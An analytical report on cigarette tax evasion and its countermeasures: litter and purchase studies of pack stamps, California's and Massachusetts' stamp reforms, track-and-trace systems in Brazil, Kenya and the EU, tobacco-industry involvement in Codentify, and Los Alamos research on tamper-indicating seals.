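New York City smokers owe $6.85 in state and city tax on every pack. Georgia charges 37 cents and Virginia 60 cents, according to Rutgers' *Why Cheap Cigarettes From Other States Are a Costly Problem*. Someone who takes 10,000 packs from Georgia to New York City avoids $64,800 in tax, but has to pay for the drive and offer buyers a discount out of that. Compared with the forger in the first section, the smuggler gains the difference between two taxes instead of a whole tax, but spends nothing on printing or equipment.

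Adding a forged New York stamp to a smuggled pack can still be worthwhile. *Empty Discarded Pack Data and the Prevalence of Illicit Trade in Cigarettes* (Aziani, Kulick and colleagues, 2017) reports that a fully taxed pack usually cost about $12.50 in New York City around 2015, while smuggled packs sold for roughly $7 to $8. If the stamp is convincing, a shop can sell a smuggled pack openly at the full price. The stamp may therefore have been worth around $5 to the smuggler and the shopkeeper together, which helps explain why forgery persists in New York even though smugglers can sell packs without it.

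A person in New York can legally have a pack of cigarettes from Virginia. Visitors bring cigarettes from home, and New York lets people carry in up to 400 for their own use. Researchers call this tax avoidance and use the term tax evasion only for illegal trade. Native American reservations are another source of cheap packs. Members of a tribe can buy cigarettes there without paying state tax, and other customers often do the same even though they owe the tax.

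The link between tax and smuggling is much weaker across countries. The CDC's *Preventing and Reducing Illicit Tobacco Trade in the United States* finds that countries with more expensive cigarettes have, if anything, a slightly smaller illicit share, and it suggests corruption as a better explanation. But in its fitted lines, corruption accounts for only 8 per cent of the variation between countries, and price for 5 per cent. Tax differences matter more within the United States, because a smuggler can drive from Georgia to New York without passing a customs post.

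### What discarded packs show

Smokers may not admit to buying untaxed cigarettes, and some do not know that they have, so researchers can collect discarded packs instead of asking. The largest dataset of this kind comes from Altria, which makes Marlboro in the United States. Its contractor gathered 106,500 packs in 23 collections across ten cities between 2010 and 2014. The contractor divided each city into circles 500 metres across and chose about one for every 100,000 residents. Teams who had not been told the purpose then walked set routes and picked up every pack they saw on the ground or in public bins.

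In New York City, 74 per cent of the packs that Aziani and colleagues could classify lacked proof that both state and city tax had been paid, as did about 70 per cent in Chicago. In six of the other cities, including Los Angeles and Miami, fewer than 9 per cent lacked proof of state tax. Of the New York packs on which nobody had paid the state's tax, 31 per cent came from Virginia and 28 per cent from abroad.

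The 74 per cent includes legal purchases, which cannot be counted from the packs alone. When the researchers counted only packs that were almost certainly illegal, mainly those with a false stamp or none, New York's figure was 14 per cent. It rose to 39 per cent when they also counted three-quarters of the packs from distant states and a quarter of those from neighbouring states and from abroad. Assumptions that treated more packs as illegal raised it to 58 per cent. The fourfold range comes entirely from guesses about how smokers obtained the same packs. Packs with false stamps made up 59 per cent of those that were almost certainly illegal, or roughly 8 per cent of New York packs.

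The method has other gaps. The stamp is on the cellophane, which was missing from more than a quarter of the packs. The sample also leaves out packs that smokers throw away at home. The contractor tested for counterfeit cigarettes, as opposed to counterfeit stamps, almost only in brands owned by Altria and its former subsidiary Philip Morris International.

Altria paid for both the collection and the analysis, the latter through the consulting firm Cornerstone Research. The paper states that neither company had any role in writing it, although one of its four authors was a principal at Cornerstone. Tobacco companies have an interest in high estimates of smuggling because they can use them to argue against higher taxes. Aziani and colleagues compare their results with a smaller study by Davis and colleagues, who collected litter in five north-eastern cities in 2011. Davis's team found the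 correct stamps on 39.3 per cent of New York packs, compared with 19.5 per cent in Altria's data for that year. In Boston, however, Davis's team found them on 51.8 per cent of packs, compared with 83.2 per cent in Altria's 2012 collection. A bias towards finding smuggling in Altria's data would not explain the Boston result. Davis's team had fewer than 300 packs per city on average, against about 5,000 for Altria, and seems to have collected only litter. Even so, two studies with similar methods should not differ this much, and a figure from any single collection deserves caution.

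### Forged stamps in New York

In *Innovations in counterfeiting tax stamps*, Kurti, von Lampe and colleagues looked specifically for forgeries. With a grant from Rutgers University, they collected 2,357 discarded packs in 2016 from a random sample of 114 small areas of New York City. They examined 449 joint city and state stamps under ultraviolet light and a microscope, and with testers developed by the stamps' manufacturer. They found that 102 of the 449 stamps (23 per cent) were counterfeit.

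The genuine stamp has a watermark that appears under ultraviolet light. On 58 of the 102 counterfeits, the researchers found a close copy with the right colour and wording, which they could tell from the real watermark only under a microscope. An inspector with only an ultraviolet lamp would have caught at most 44 of the counterfeits, and about one in seven of the stamps that passed would have been counterfeit.

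The 23 per cent is a share of New York stamps only, so it excludes the many packs with stamps from elsewhere. Any litter study that accepts New York stamps on sight will count some forgeries as taxed packs and so overstate compliance.

The newest count, in *Cigarette trafficking in New York City* (2025), covers 252 packs from 30 census tracts across the city in February 2024. Of these, 16.6 per cent had the proper city stamp, down from 39.3 per cent in 2011 and 23.7 per cent in 2015. Georgia had overtaken Virginia as the main source, with 27.8 per cent of packs to Virginia's 20.6 per cent. Another 20.2 per cent had no stamp, up from 12.1 per cent in 2015. With so few packs, chance could move the 16.6 per cent by nearly five points in either direction, so the fall since 2015 is less certain than the fall since 2011.

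A growing share of untaxed packs does not necessarily mean more of them. Adult smoking in the city fell from 14.3 per cent in 2015 to 9.7 per cent in 2022, according to Rutgers. If the remaining smokers buy as many packs each as before, and the litter is representative, the number of packs without a city stamp fell by about a quarter.

### What shops sell to strangers

Researchers cannot tell who sold a littered pack. For *Limited indications of tax stamp discordance and counterfeiting on cigarette packs*, Lee, Golden and Ribisl had collectors buy packs over the counter. Between June and October 2012, the collectors bought one pack of either Marlboro Red or Newport Green in each of 2,147 shops in 97 counties. The National Cancer Institute funded the work. One of the three researchers had been an expert consultant in lawsuits against cigarette manufacturers, so research that the industry does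 not fund can also involve possible conflicts of interest.

Stamps were present on 2,033 packs, and the rest came from places that do not require them. Only one pack had the wrong state's stamp, and two lacked a required local stamp. These results differ greatly from those of the litter studies, perhaps partly because much of the litter comes from legal shopping trips. The collectors were also strangers who made no special requests, and smokers in the Bronx have told researchers that clerks sell untaxed packs only to familiar customers or people who know the code words. The sample also favoured shops that answered the telephone, which may be larger and more law-abiding.

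Lee and colleagues did not test the stamps for forgery, so they would have counted a good copy of the right state's stamp as correct. They cite an earlier study in New York City, in which young women bought packs without asking for anything illegal. Fifteen per cent of the packs had an out-of-state or counterfeit stamp, and about two-thirds of those stamps were counterfeit.

The purchase study is more informative about wear. It found damage on 264 of 1,723 heat-applied stamps (15 per cent) and on none of the 310 encrypted stamps. The identification number was incomplete on 12 per cent of the heat-applied stamps, and 4 per cent were too damaged to identify. The Marlboro packs were only 87 days old on average. Wear makes it harder for an inspector to tell whether a stamp is genuine, and may make it impossible to trace the firm that applied it. Only California and Massachusetts used encrypted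 stamps in 2012, so local conditions could explain some of the difference. But if encrypted stamps had been damaged at the same rate as heat-applied ones, about 47 of the 310 would have shown damage.

### Comparing sales with surveys

A third method uses health surveys instead of packs. Researchers estimate how many cigarettes people in a state smoke, subtract the number taxed by that state, and attribute the difference to smuggling. In *Cigarette Taxes and Smuggling*, LaFaive, Nesbit and Hoffer (2025) used a statistical model of this kind to estimate that 53 per cent of the cigarettes smoked in California in 2023, and 52 per cent of those smoked in New York, came from outside the state's legal market. They wrote for the Mackinac Center, a free-market think tank funded by businesses, foundations and individuals.

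The newest estimates, published in 2026, cover 2024. The Mackinac Center's *New data* puts New York back in first place with 61 per cent. The nine-point rise in one year is large, but New York State had increased its tax in 2023. The Tax Foundation, which works with the Mackinac Center on these estimates, puts the states' combined net loss for 2023 at more than $4.4 billion.

These figures cover whole states every year, which no litter study does. However, any error in the surveys or the model carries over into the smuggling estimate. People tend to under-report how much they smoke, which would make the gap too small. The Mackinac Center also labels legal cross-border shopping as smuggling, which makes illegal trade look larger. Its estimates are therefore more useful for following trends than for measuring the amount of illegal trade.

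In Michigan, the estimated share of cigarettes that were smuggled fell from more than 34 per cent in 2006 to 17 per cent in 2024, but the cause is hard to establish. The state introduced an encrypted stamp and new police teams around 2014, years after the decline began. The Mackinac Center attributes the decline mainly to tax increases in other states, which made Michigan a less attractive destination for smugglers.

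### California changes its stamp

California's tax was 10 cents a pack until 1989, and the state's Board of Equalization, which then collected it, considered evasion insignificant. Evasion became a serious problem when the tax reached 87 cents. Fleenor's *California Schemin'* describes a ring that allegedly brought in millions of packs from North Carolina, which had no tax stamps, and put counterfeit California stamps on them. The reported loss of $4.3 million corresponds to about 4.9 million packs. In December 2002, armed robbers tied up the staff of a distribution centre in Merced and took rolls of stamps as well as cigarettes.

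Between July 2001 and September 2002, state inspectors made about 1,300 shop inspections and found counterfeit stamps or cigarettes in 25 per cent of them. In 2003 the Board used this rate to estimate that shops were evading $238 million a year. It added $54 million for smokers who bought online or in other states, for a total of $292 million.

The California State Auditor found two faults in this estimate. Inspectors had concentrated on large cities and skipped the big grocery chains, so they had visited the shops most likely to break the law. The Board had also assumed that 85,000 shops sold cigarettes, but only about 40,000 later registered. Correcting the number of shops alone reduced the estimate from $238 million to $112 million. Researchers at the University of California, San Francisco, estimated total evasion at $7 million to $45 million. The auditor concluded that the true figure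 was probably between their estimate and the Board's.

From January 2004, every importer, manufacturer, distributor, wholesaler and shop needed a licence and could buy only from other licensed firms. Previously, only distributors had needed a cigarette licence. The Board added 80 posts, and inspections rose from about 1,200 a year to well over 10,000. The encrypted stamp became compulsory in January 2005.

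The auditor compared tax receipts with what they would have been if sales had kept falling by 3 per cent a year from their 2002 level.

| Year | Licences for the whole trade | Encrypted stamp | Receipts above the trend |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2004 | yes | no | about $27 million |
| 2005 | yes | yes | about $73 million |

The figure for 2004 leaves out a late payment from a distributor that had gone bankrupt the year before. The new stamp was not yet in use in 2004, so if the assumed trend is right, licensing and inspection evidently produced at least some of that year's gain. The larger gain in 2005 could have come from the new stamp or from a licensing system that was by then better established, and the auditor concluded that nobody could separate the two effects.

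Inspection results have the same problem. The share of inspected shops selling packs with counterfeit stamps fell from 25 per cent in 2001–02 to 9 per cent in 2004–05, but the new stamp was in use for only half of the second period. The number of visits also rose steeply. If inspectors had started with the most suspicious shops and then moved on to ordinary ones, the share would have fallen even if no shopkeeper had changed behaviour.

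Later accounts credit the stamp with more than this evidence supports. The CDC attributes $125 million in recovered tax to the stamp's first 20 months. Convenience Store News' *California Leads the Way in Fighting Tobacco Tax Evasion* had already repeated almost the same figure from a 2005 Los Angeles Times report. The stamp became compulsory only in January 2005, so some of those 20 months must have come before then. The Board's chief economist later estimated the gain from both reforms at $75 million over 27 months. The higher figure may include other receipts, such as licence fees and tax on cigars.

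The package of reforms was worth its cost, whichever of them raised the extra revenue. The old decals cost 42 cents per thousand and the first encrypted stamps $4.77. For the roughly 1.2 billion packs that California taxed in 2005, the difference comes to about $5 million a year. Licensing and enforcement cost $9.2 million over their first two financial years. The total is far below even the lower estimate of extra revenue.

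There is better evidence that forgery became rare. The share of inspections that ended in a seizure fell from more than 15 per cent to about 1 per cent in ten years, according to a Board member, George Runner, in SCVNews. Figures from Aziani and colleagues on Altria's collections in Los Angeles between 2011 and 2014 imply that no more than about one pack in 200 there had a counterfeit stamp. But California was still losing money to evasion. CStore Decisions' *California Rolls Out Improved Cigarette Tax Stamp* (2010) put the annual loss at $182 million when the state introduced a second encrypted stamp at the end of 2010.

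California then gave smugglers much stronger reasons to return by raising the tax by $2.00 a pack in 2017 and banning menthol and other flavoured cigarettes in late 2022. In May and June 2023, a contractor working for Altria collected 15,000 discarded packs in ten Californian cities. LaFaive and colleagues report that about 28 per cent were foreign or duty-free packs, and another quarter were American packs with no stamp. Menthol cigarettes made up about 21 per cent of the packs, close to their 25 per cent share of legal sales before the ban. The encrypted stamp was still in use, but sellers of unstamped packs had no need to copy it because their customers were willing to buy cigarettes without one.

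### Licences, stamps and inspectors

The CDC advises states to combine licensing, marking and enforcement, which it calls a "three-legged stool". Licensing helps the state know which shops to visit and lets it revoke the licences of those that cheat. Stamps let inspectors pick out untaxed packs, and inspections give shopkeepers a reason not to stock them. The National Academies' *Interventions in the Illicit Tobacco Market* similarly finds licensing and digital stamps useful when states also step up enforcement.

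The advice is sensible, but California's experience is better evidence for the whole package than for any one part, because no state has tested the parts separately. Massachusetts also made its changes together. It introduced an encrypted stamp in 2010 and began checking about a third of its shops each year. Cigarette tax then brought in an average of $551 million a year over three years, compared with $555 million in the year before. Because smoking was declining, the state had expected revenue to fall by a further $11 million to $17 million each year, which would have given an average of about $521 million to $533 million. The gain was therefore around $18 million to $30 million a year, but no estimate separates the effect of the stamp from that of the checks.

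Massachusetts also has shopkeepers check stamps. They can buy a credit-card-sized device for about $20 that verifies the stamp, and the law requires them to inspect deliveries and return anything improperly stamped. This helps honest shopkeepers avoid being cheated by suppliers, but it does not stop shopkeepers who want untaxed stock. Chicago instead sought tips from customers, offering $100 for any that led to action against a shop. Smokers who enjoy the lower price have little reason to report a shop, but neighbours and rival shopkeepers may.

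Closing one route for untaxed cigarettes can move the trade to another. In June 2010 New York changed its law so that wholesalers had to pay tax in advance on most of the cigarettes they supplied to reservations. A study of discarded packs in the South Bronx, summarised by Aziani and colleagues, found that reservation packs then almost disappeared, while the share of packs with no stamp rose from 18.3 per cent to 66.3 per cent.

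A state that tightens its controls on cigarettes still depends on other states that have little reason to help. LaFaive and colleagues estimate that Virginia's treasury gained more than $62 million in 2023 from cigarettes that people bought there and smoked elsewhere. In January 2015, Virginia was one of nine states that did not license tobacco shops. The stamps used by California, Massachusetts and Michigan cannot show where a smuggled pack left the legal trade in another state. In 2009, Congress authorized the Food and Drug Administration to require a national system that would track each pack by serial number, but the agency has not yet written the rules.

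## Tobacco tracking by serial number

Most illegal cigarettes sold in Canada in the early 1990s came from the country's own major manufacturers. The companies exported them to the United States without paying Canadian tax, and smugglers brought them back. *Controlling Illicit Tobacco Trade* (Ross, 2015) reports that illegal sales rose from 1.27 billion cigarettes in 1990 to 14.21 billion in 1993. In 2008 and 2010 the companies agreed to pay a total of C$1.7 billion in fines and restitution for their part in the smuggling. An inspector who found one of these packs might see that it was genuine and untaxed but could not tell which trader had let it out of the legal supply chain, which is the information track and trace is meant to provide.

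### From the production line to the shop

In a full system, an agency independent of the manufacturer issues the codes and never reuses one. The factory prints a code on every pack or applies a stamp that already carries one. A scanner on the production line then activates the code by recording in a database when and where the factory made the pack. If thieves stole a roll of these stamps, as robbers did with older ones in California in 2002, any inspector's scanner would show that the codes had never been activated.

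Machines next put the packs into cartons, the cartons into cases and the cases onto pallets. Each carton, case and pallet has its own code, which the database links to the codes of everything it holds. If a pallet holds 10,000 packs, a warehouse worker can record the movement of all of them by scanning one label. Traders scan the goods whenever they send or receive them, until the packs reach a shop.

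Suppose an inspector in Dublin finds a pack with a genuine Polish stamp. The stamp shows only that somebody paid tax in Poland, but the records for the pack's serial number show that the factory sent it to a wholesaler in Warsaw, who never recorded passing it on. The pack must have left the legal chain at that wholesaler or soon afterwards. The wholesaler may have sold it to smugglers, lost it to thieves or forgotten to scan a delivery, so one pack proves little. A few hundred packs with the same last entry would give investigators good reason to inspect the wholesaler.

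The records can also reveal a problem before anyone finds a smuggled pack. If a manufacturer ships far more cigarettes to a small market than people there smoke, the surplus is probably going elsewhere. British American Tobacco was fined £650,000 in 2014 for oversupplying Belgium, though the fine was later reduced to £10,000 (Gilmore, Gallagher and Rowell, 2018, *Tobacco industry's elaborate attempts to control a global track and trace system*).

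Tracking systems normally record a pack's movements only as far as the shop. For the Virginia packs that end up in New York, the records could identify the shop that received them but not the customer who drove them north. Counterfeiters can also copy the code from a real pack. According to ITSA, the trade association for tax stamps, the consultancy KPMG reported that authorities had found counterfeits with false stamps and working QR codes. A database can reveal a copied code when the same number appears in two places, but only if somebody scans the packs.

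### Brazil puts counters in the factories

Brazil tried to curb cigarette smuggling through taxes before it tried tracking. Its cigarette exports grew more than 8,000-fold between 1988 and 1998, and most of them came back as contraband. In 1999 the government imposed a 150 per cent tax on exports to neighbouring countries. Exports fell rapidly, but new factories in Paraguay began to supply the smugglers instead. The government also cut the excise from about 40 per cent of the retail price to about 25 per cent, hoping that cheap legal brands would displace illegal ones.

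Ross judges that the low-tax policy failed because manufacturers did not lower their prices. The arithmetic of forgery in the first section, where a tax cut reduces the evader's gain, does not hold when manufacturers keep the tax cut, because an illegal seller's earnings depend on the price of legal cigarettes. The Finance Ministry estimated that in 2006 smugglers brought in 21 billion cigarettes and small domestic manufacturers sold another 16 billion untaxed.

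A federal law of June 2007 dealt with the second group by requiring every manufacturer to have counters on all its production lines, where the tax stamp goes on, and to send the counts to the revenue service. The Brazilian Mint prints the stamps and is responsible for installing and maintaining the equipment, and the manufacturers reimburse it. A manufacturer who obstructed the installation or interfered with the equipment risked losing its licence and being fined the full commercial value of its output.

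SICPA, a Swiss company that makes security inks, managed the system when it started in 2008. Each stamp has an invisible code, and sensors on the packaging line check both the code and the ink. If a stamp has no readable code, belongs to another manufacturer or is for the wrong tax class, the system alerts the revenue service. It covered 160 lines at 19 licensed manufacturers, which together produced about 4.9 billion packs a year.

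The revenue service previously relied on manufacturers' own tax statements, much as the Stamp Office relied on card makers' sworn returns, and audited the statements later. Modern machinery makes this approach riskier. The Brazilian equipment can activate codes on 700 packs a minute, so an undeclared eight-hour shift at that speed would produce 336,000 packs.

### What the counters found

In its first two years the system exposed illicit activity by seven manufacturers, which then closed. Ross concludes that it solved the problem of domestic evasion and attributes the decline in illegal smoking mainly to the end of undeclared domestic production. One estimate puts that production at 10 billion cigarettes a year between 2000 and 2009, well below the ministry's figure for 2006.

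Market estimates support this conclusion less clearly than the closures do. Ross reproduces per-person consumption figures from ERC, a commercial data company. The shares in the last column are calculated from those figures.

| Year | Taxed cigarettes per person | Untaxed cigarettes per person | Untaxed share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2003 | 544 | 163 | 23% |
| 2005 | 549 | 129 | 19% |
| 2007 | 565 | 102 | 15% |
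| 2009 | 504 | 87 | 15% |
| 2010 | 487 | 93 | 16% |

Untaxed smoking fell by 61 cigarettes per person in the four years before the counters were introduced, but by only 9 in the next three. Brazil had about 190 million people, so the disappearance of 10 billion cigarettes should have reduced the figure by more than 50. Either smuggled cigarettes replaced most of the undeclared ones or ERC had missed much of the undeclared output. The tobacco industry's estimates of the untaxed share of consumption also changed little, from 28.7 per cent in 2007 to 26.4 per cent in 2010. The first independent estimate was about 20 per cent.

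The tax revenue figures seem more encouraging, but they cannot separate the effect of the counters from that of higher tax rates. Between 2006 and 2013, receipts from tobacco excise rose by 47.5 per cent after inflation, although legal sales fell. From 2007, the government also raised cigarette taxes faster than inflation.

### Why the system stopped at the border

Paraguayan factories continued to supply about 20 billion illegal cigarettes a year. Brazilian law could not require counters in those factories, and the database had no record of their packs. Inspectors could identify the packs without a scanner because they had no Brazilian stamp. The difficulty was stopping the supply and punishing the sellers. Ross notes that courts rarely sent smugglers to prison, and that penalties were lower for a brand legal in Paraguay than for a counterfeit. Euromonitor, a market research company, estimated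 that illicit consumption rose by 8.2 per cent between 2011 and 2012.

Brazil had more control over its own exports. From 2012 it required a visible code on every export pack and carton, so that officers could recognise any that came back. Exporters also had to pay the tax first and claim a credit once the goods had left. They owed the full Brazilian tax if they could not document within 120 days that taxes had been paid in the destination country, or if the cigarettes returned as contraband, which gave them a reason to choose their customers carefully.

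Even inside Brazil, the system did not follow packs after they left the factory. A scan could identify the manufacturer and the time of production, but not the wholesaler who had diverted a pack. The system therefore improved reconciliation, but tracing the smuggled supply would have required Paraguay to number its own packs and share the records. When Ross was writing in 2015, the two countries had begun to discuss sharing data, and Paraguay had started work on a tracking system.

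### Kenya's before-and-after figures

Kenya's revenue authority chose SICPA for a similar system in December 2012, and the work was complete by March 2014. Between 2013 and 2015 legal sales of cigarettes and cigars rose by 49 per cent and tobacco tax revenue by 20 per cent, according to government figures that Gilmore and colleagues cite. Such a large rise in legal sales suggests that tracking had some effect.

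The figures still call for caution because they come from the government that had bought the system, and there is no comparison with a similar country that did without one. They also imply that the average tax collected on each item fell by about a fifth. Manufacturers may have mainly been hiding cheap brands with a low tax, or the two percentages may cover different products. If the first explanation is right, the extra sales brought in much less tax than the 49 per cent suggests.

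### Who should keep the register

In November 2012, shortly before Kenya awarded the contract, countries adopted the Protocol to Eliminate Illicit Trade in Tobacco Products, a supplement to the World Health Organization's tobacco convention. The treaty requires each member country to track tobacco products and to ensure that every pack made in or imported into its territory has a unique, secure marking. Under the treaty, a country's tracking obligations "shall not be performed by or delegated to the tobacco industry".

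This rule was a response to the industry's record. Researchers estimated that about a third of the world's cigarette exports in the 1990s ended up on the illegal market. A manufacturer earns its money when it sells to a distributor, wherever the cigarettes go next, and smuggling can help it enter closed markets or undercut a tax. If the manufacturer keeps the register, it controls the evidence of its own oversupply. A register would also give it valuable data on its competitors' sales. Gilmore and colleagues cite leaked documents indicating that BAT paid informants in Africa for data on rival companies and used the data to gain influence with tax authorities.

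The industry had already developed its own system, called Codentify. Philip Morris International (PMI) patented it in the mid-2000s and in 2010 licensed it free of charge to its three main competitors, including BAT. Equipment on the production line generates a 12-character code from the time and place of production and prints it on the pack. The code has no physical security feature. Because the factory generates the codes itself, the state has no stock of stamps to compare with the factory's output.

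The companies set out to make Codentify look independent. Their joint agreement called for an "independent reputable organization" to promote it and operate it for governments, but other documents show that the companies had already picked the candidates. In 2011 they set up an association in Zurich, whose brochure promised full government control without mentioning that the industry had developed and patented the technology. The following year PMI gave Interpol €15 million to work with the association.

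Kenya's tender provides the most detailed evidence. BAT's staff worked through FractureCode, a Danish company, instead of bidding under BAT's own name. Their aim, according to one email, was "fighting/amending/cancelling" a tender that seemed to favour SICPA. BAT obtained the tender documents for FractureCode, hired a consultant to represent it and drafted its letter of protest. The Danish embassy wrote to the revenue authority on FractureCode's behalf and then billed the company for nine hours' work. It is unclear whether either the embassy or the revenue authority knew about BAT's involvement.

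In response, the industry's Zurich association sold Codentify in June 2016 to a new company, Inexto, reportedly for one Swiss franc. PMI said that the system now complied with the WHO convention, and in 2018 it told the *Guardian* that it had transferred all the Codentify trademarks to Inexto. Inexto's managing director, Philippe Chatelain, has suggested that the company rebuilt the system from scratch. But Chatelain and two other senior figures at Inexto had worked for PMI for years and were among Codentify's inventors.

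Gilmore and colleagues would rule out any system based on technology that the industry has ever owned. This is stricter than the wording of the protocol, which covers who does the tracking but not who invented the technology. A government could buy software from Inexto and run it under its own control, but it would still depend on Inexto for repairs and updates. After Codentify, it would have little reason to trust assurances of independence. The researchers specialise in tobacco control, and part of their evidence comes from allegations that a former BAT employee made in an employment dispute. The case over Kenya is stronger because it relies mostly on emails by BAT's own staff.

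Countries were slow to adopt the protocol. It needed 40 ratifications to take effect and had only six when the National Research Council's *Understanding the U.S. Illicit Tobacco Market* (2015) called it "essentially toothless". It came into force in 2018. *Do almost 200 billion unique identifiers on tobacco products facilitate investigations* (Joossens and Roman, October 2025) reported that 57 per cent of member countries said they had a tracking system. An interim system for countries to query one another's records had existed since September 2023 but was still not operational. Without it, an inspector who finds a foreign pack has to ask the other country for help case by case.

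### The European Union's system

The European Union has tracked cigarettes and rolling tobacco since 2019 and all other tobacco products since May 2024. Separate organisations issue the codes, store the data and supply the devices that protect the equipment from tampering. The European Commission must ensure that these organisations are independent. It also approves the companies that run the primary databases and appoints the operator of a secondary database.

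By February 2023 the system held data on 112 billion codes. Joossens and Roman, of the Smoke Free Partnership, a Brussels campaign group, estimated that it would hold 180 to 200 billion by the end of 2025. They pointed out that, after six years, nobody had published a report on the system's effectiveness. It was not publicly known how many investigations had used the data or whether police forces had access to it.

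Two official reviews in 2026 only partly filled this gap. The European Commission's *Evaluation of the Tobacco Products Directive* (2026) reports that ten member states rated traceability among the most efficiently run parts of tobacco regulation. These ratings concern administration, not how many smugglers the system has helped to catch. The Commission also describes supervising the system as very resource-intensive. According to Agence Europe's *Tobacco control framework must evolve to respond to market developments*, the evaluation makes strengthening the system a priority for new legislation.

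The second review, the European Court of Auditors' *Combating the illicit trade in tobacco in the EU* (2026), examined enforcement more broadly and did not test the tracking system itself. The auditors found no reliable estimate of the size of the illegal market and no overall assessment of whether EU action was working. Sharing tracking data across borders is of little use unless investigators also cooperate, and the auditors found signs of cooperation with other member states in only 14 of the 40 seizures they checked, ten in each of four countries.

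The best-known market figures come from an annual KPMG report commissioned by a tobacco manufacturer. KPMG estimated the illegal market in 2025 at 41.8 billion cigarettes, or 10.3 per cent of EU consumption, the highest level in more than a decade (EU Reporter, 2026). Counterfeits made up 44 per cent of the illegal market, according to Eunews (2026). The Court of Auditors advises caution about KPMG's work, but the Court's report also describes a shift towards counterfeits and illegal factories in almost all member states.

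This shift takes the trade largely beyond the reach of tracking. Illegal factories do not apply for codes, and the EU has no tracing rules for the raw tobacco and machinery they need. These factories typically last two to four months, but their owners can recover the setup costs within weeks. At one site in Spain, officers seized about three million packs of counterfeit cigarettes. Some seized equipment may return to the trade, since Romanian law allows the authorities to auction it and they cannot effectively monitor how buyers use it.

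The share of genuine packs among seizures has fallen, as one would expect if tracking had made diversion riskier, but the fall began long before 2019. In earlier KPMG figures, the manufacturers' own cigarettes made up 89 per cent of the EU's illegal market in 2007 and 58 per cent in 2016. Tracking may have continued a trend that lawsuits and changes in export practice had started, but the available figures cannot show how much it contributed.

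*Tobacco Taxes and Illicit Trade in the EU*, a policy note by the economic research institute wiiw, also lists securing the system's independence from the tobacco industry among the measures still needed. About half of the member states have voluntary agreements with tobacco companies on fighting illegal trade. In the four countries the auditors visited, customs officials did not know what these agreements contained. The officials did value the companies' help in examining machinery and recognising fakes, which manufacturers can offer without any control over the register.

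### Costs and suppliers' claims

Brazilian manufacturers paid 3.34 centavos a pack for the system in 2011, or about 2 US cents, and the cost to the government was minimal. The fee was nearly four times the price of California's first encrypted stamps, though it also covered the factory equipment. At 4.9 billion packs a year, it came to about 164 million reais, roughly 3 per cent of what the excise raised in 2013.

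The EU has no comparable figure because the Commission found companies' estimates too sparse and inconsistent to produce a reliable total. More than 40 per cent of the firms it consulted were concerned about the cost of the rules on labelling, packaging and traceability. Makers of products other than cigarettes had to invest heavily in adapting their production lines.

Some of the claims about whether these costs are worthwhile come from companies with something to sell. ITSA argues that governments should combine serial numbers with physical stamps, because an expert can prove in court that a stamp is false, while a purely digital code offers no such evidence. It accuses KPMG of using selected testimonials to play down the role of stamps. Leaked documents show that the tobacco companies feared the cost of systems like SICPA's and their lack of control over them, and planned to persuade governments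 that stamps were inferior to Codentify.

ITSA is right that a printer can reproduce a code perfectly, whereas an expert can find differences in forged inks and paper. This supports the claim that special materials help detect forgeries, but not the larger claim about recovered revenue, which suppliers have an interest in making. Ross's chart of Brazilian production and tax revenue, for example, comes from a presentation that SICPA gave to the World Bank. It covers 2004 to 2011, a period that includes the tax increases as well as the introduction of the counters. The seven factory closures are more persuasive because they are specific events connected with the system.

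The EU's staggered introduction allows a better test. The EU began tracking water-pipe tobacco and other products in May 2024, five years after cigarettes, and its anti-fraud office has broken down seizure data by product type since 2023. Analysts could compare seizures of genuine water-pipe tobacco before and after tracking began, using cigarettes as a control. The comparison would be rough, because there is little data from before the change and seizures depend on where officers look, but the figures would not come from tobacco companies or stamp makers.

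## Tamper-indicating seals

The label on a pallet of cigarettes is an accurate record of the packs inside only if nobody has opened the pallet since the factory closed it. Shippers, customs officers and nuclear inspectors have the same problem, and many of them use seals, which are meant to show whether something has been opened. Tests in the 1990s and 2000s showed that a practised intruder could defeat every design examined. Nuclear inspectors still rely on seals, but combine them with other checks.

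### What a seal needs from people

A seal's only purpose is to leave evidence of tampering for somebody to find later. It doesn't need to delay an intruder like a lock or call for help during a break-in like a burglar alarm, so many seals are flimsy enough to tear by hand. In *Tamper-Indicating Seals* (Johnston, 2006), the physicist Roger Johnston objects to calling seals "tamper-proof", because a seal that nobody could damage would not record a break-in.

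Seals can be strips of tape, loops of wire or plastic, metal bolts or fibre-optic cables. The paper wrapper that Parliament required on playing cards from 1862 worked much the same way. Johnston estimates that Americans install or inspect well over 10 million seals a day, not counting packaging on food and medicine. Railways adopted cheap disposable seals in the 1880s and 1890s. If the seal on a boxcar was intact when the train arrived, nobody had to count the contents.

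A tamper-indicating seal saves labour only if someone inspects it, knows what an intact one looks like and acts on what they find. All three steps can fail. Some inspectors report checks they never made, and most have no intact sample for comparison. Inspectors also need the original seal's serial number to tell whether it has been replaced with another of the same type.

Seal inspection results are hard to act on. *Towards Better Tamper and Intrusion Detection* (Johnston, Garcia and Pacheco, 2003) reports that about 2 per cent of inspected seals look doubtful, with a range of 0.1 to 5 per cent. The causes include wear, accidental damage and faulty installation as well as tampering. Suppose a port inspects 10,000 seals and finds 200 doubtful ones, including those on all five containers that intruders have opened. Staff who search all 200 containers will find nothing wrong in 195 of them.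 Unless the port has decided in advance what to do about doubtful seals, its inspectors may well start to let these containers through without a search.

A stricter inspector catches more intruders but also accuses more honest shippers. Johnston's team saw this when it asked volunteers to pick out forged impressions of ancient-style clay seals. The volunteers knew that forgeries were a small minority, but they still called far too many impressions fake, and nearly a third of their answers were wrong. When the team tested 72 tamper-detection specialists at a conference on seals, they did no better than chance at identifying which food and drug packages a student had opened and closed again.

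### The Los Alamos tests

Most of the published evidence on seals comes from the Vulnerability Assessment Team at Los Alamos National Laboratory, an American nuclear weapons laboratory. Johnston led the team from 1992. Its members included physicists, an artist and a former car-body repairer, according to *Assessing the Vulnerability of Tamper-Indicating Seals* (Johnston, 2005). The team tried to "defeat" each seal, which meant opening and reclosing it, or replacing it with a substitute, without the usual inspection revealing anything. Simply cutting a seal off did not count, because an inspector would notice it was missing.

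By 1997 the team had examined 94 seal designs and defeated all of them, in 132 ways. Johnston and Garcia, in *Physical Security and Tamper-Indicating Devices*, report that one person could carry the equipment for any of these attacks. The next major report, *Efficacy of Tamper Indicating Devices* (Johnston, Garcia and Pacheco, 2002), covers 198 seals and 289 attacks. Its abstract calls the 198 seals "additional", but the team's later totals of 213 and 244 imply that they include the original 94. Johnston (2006), in *New Research on Tamper-Indicating Seals*, reports that the team had defeated all 244.

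| | 94 seals, all attacks | 198 seals, all attacks | 244 seals, fastest attack on each |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean time | 4.3 minutes | 3.9 minutes | 1.4 minutes |
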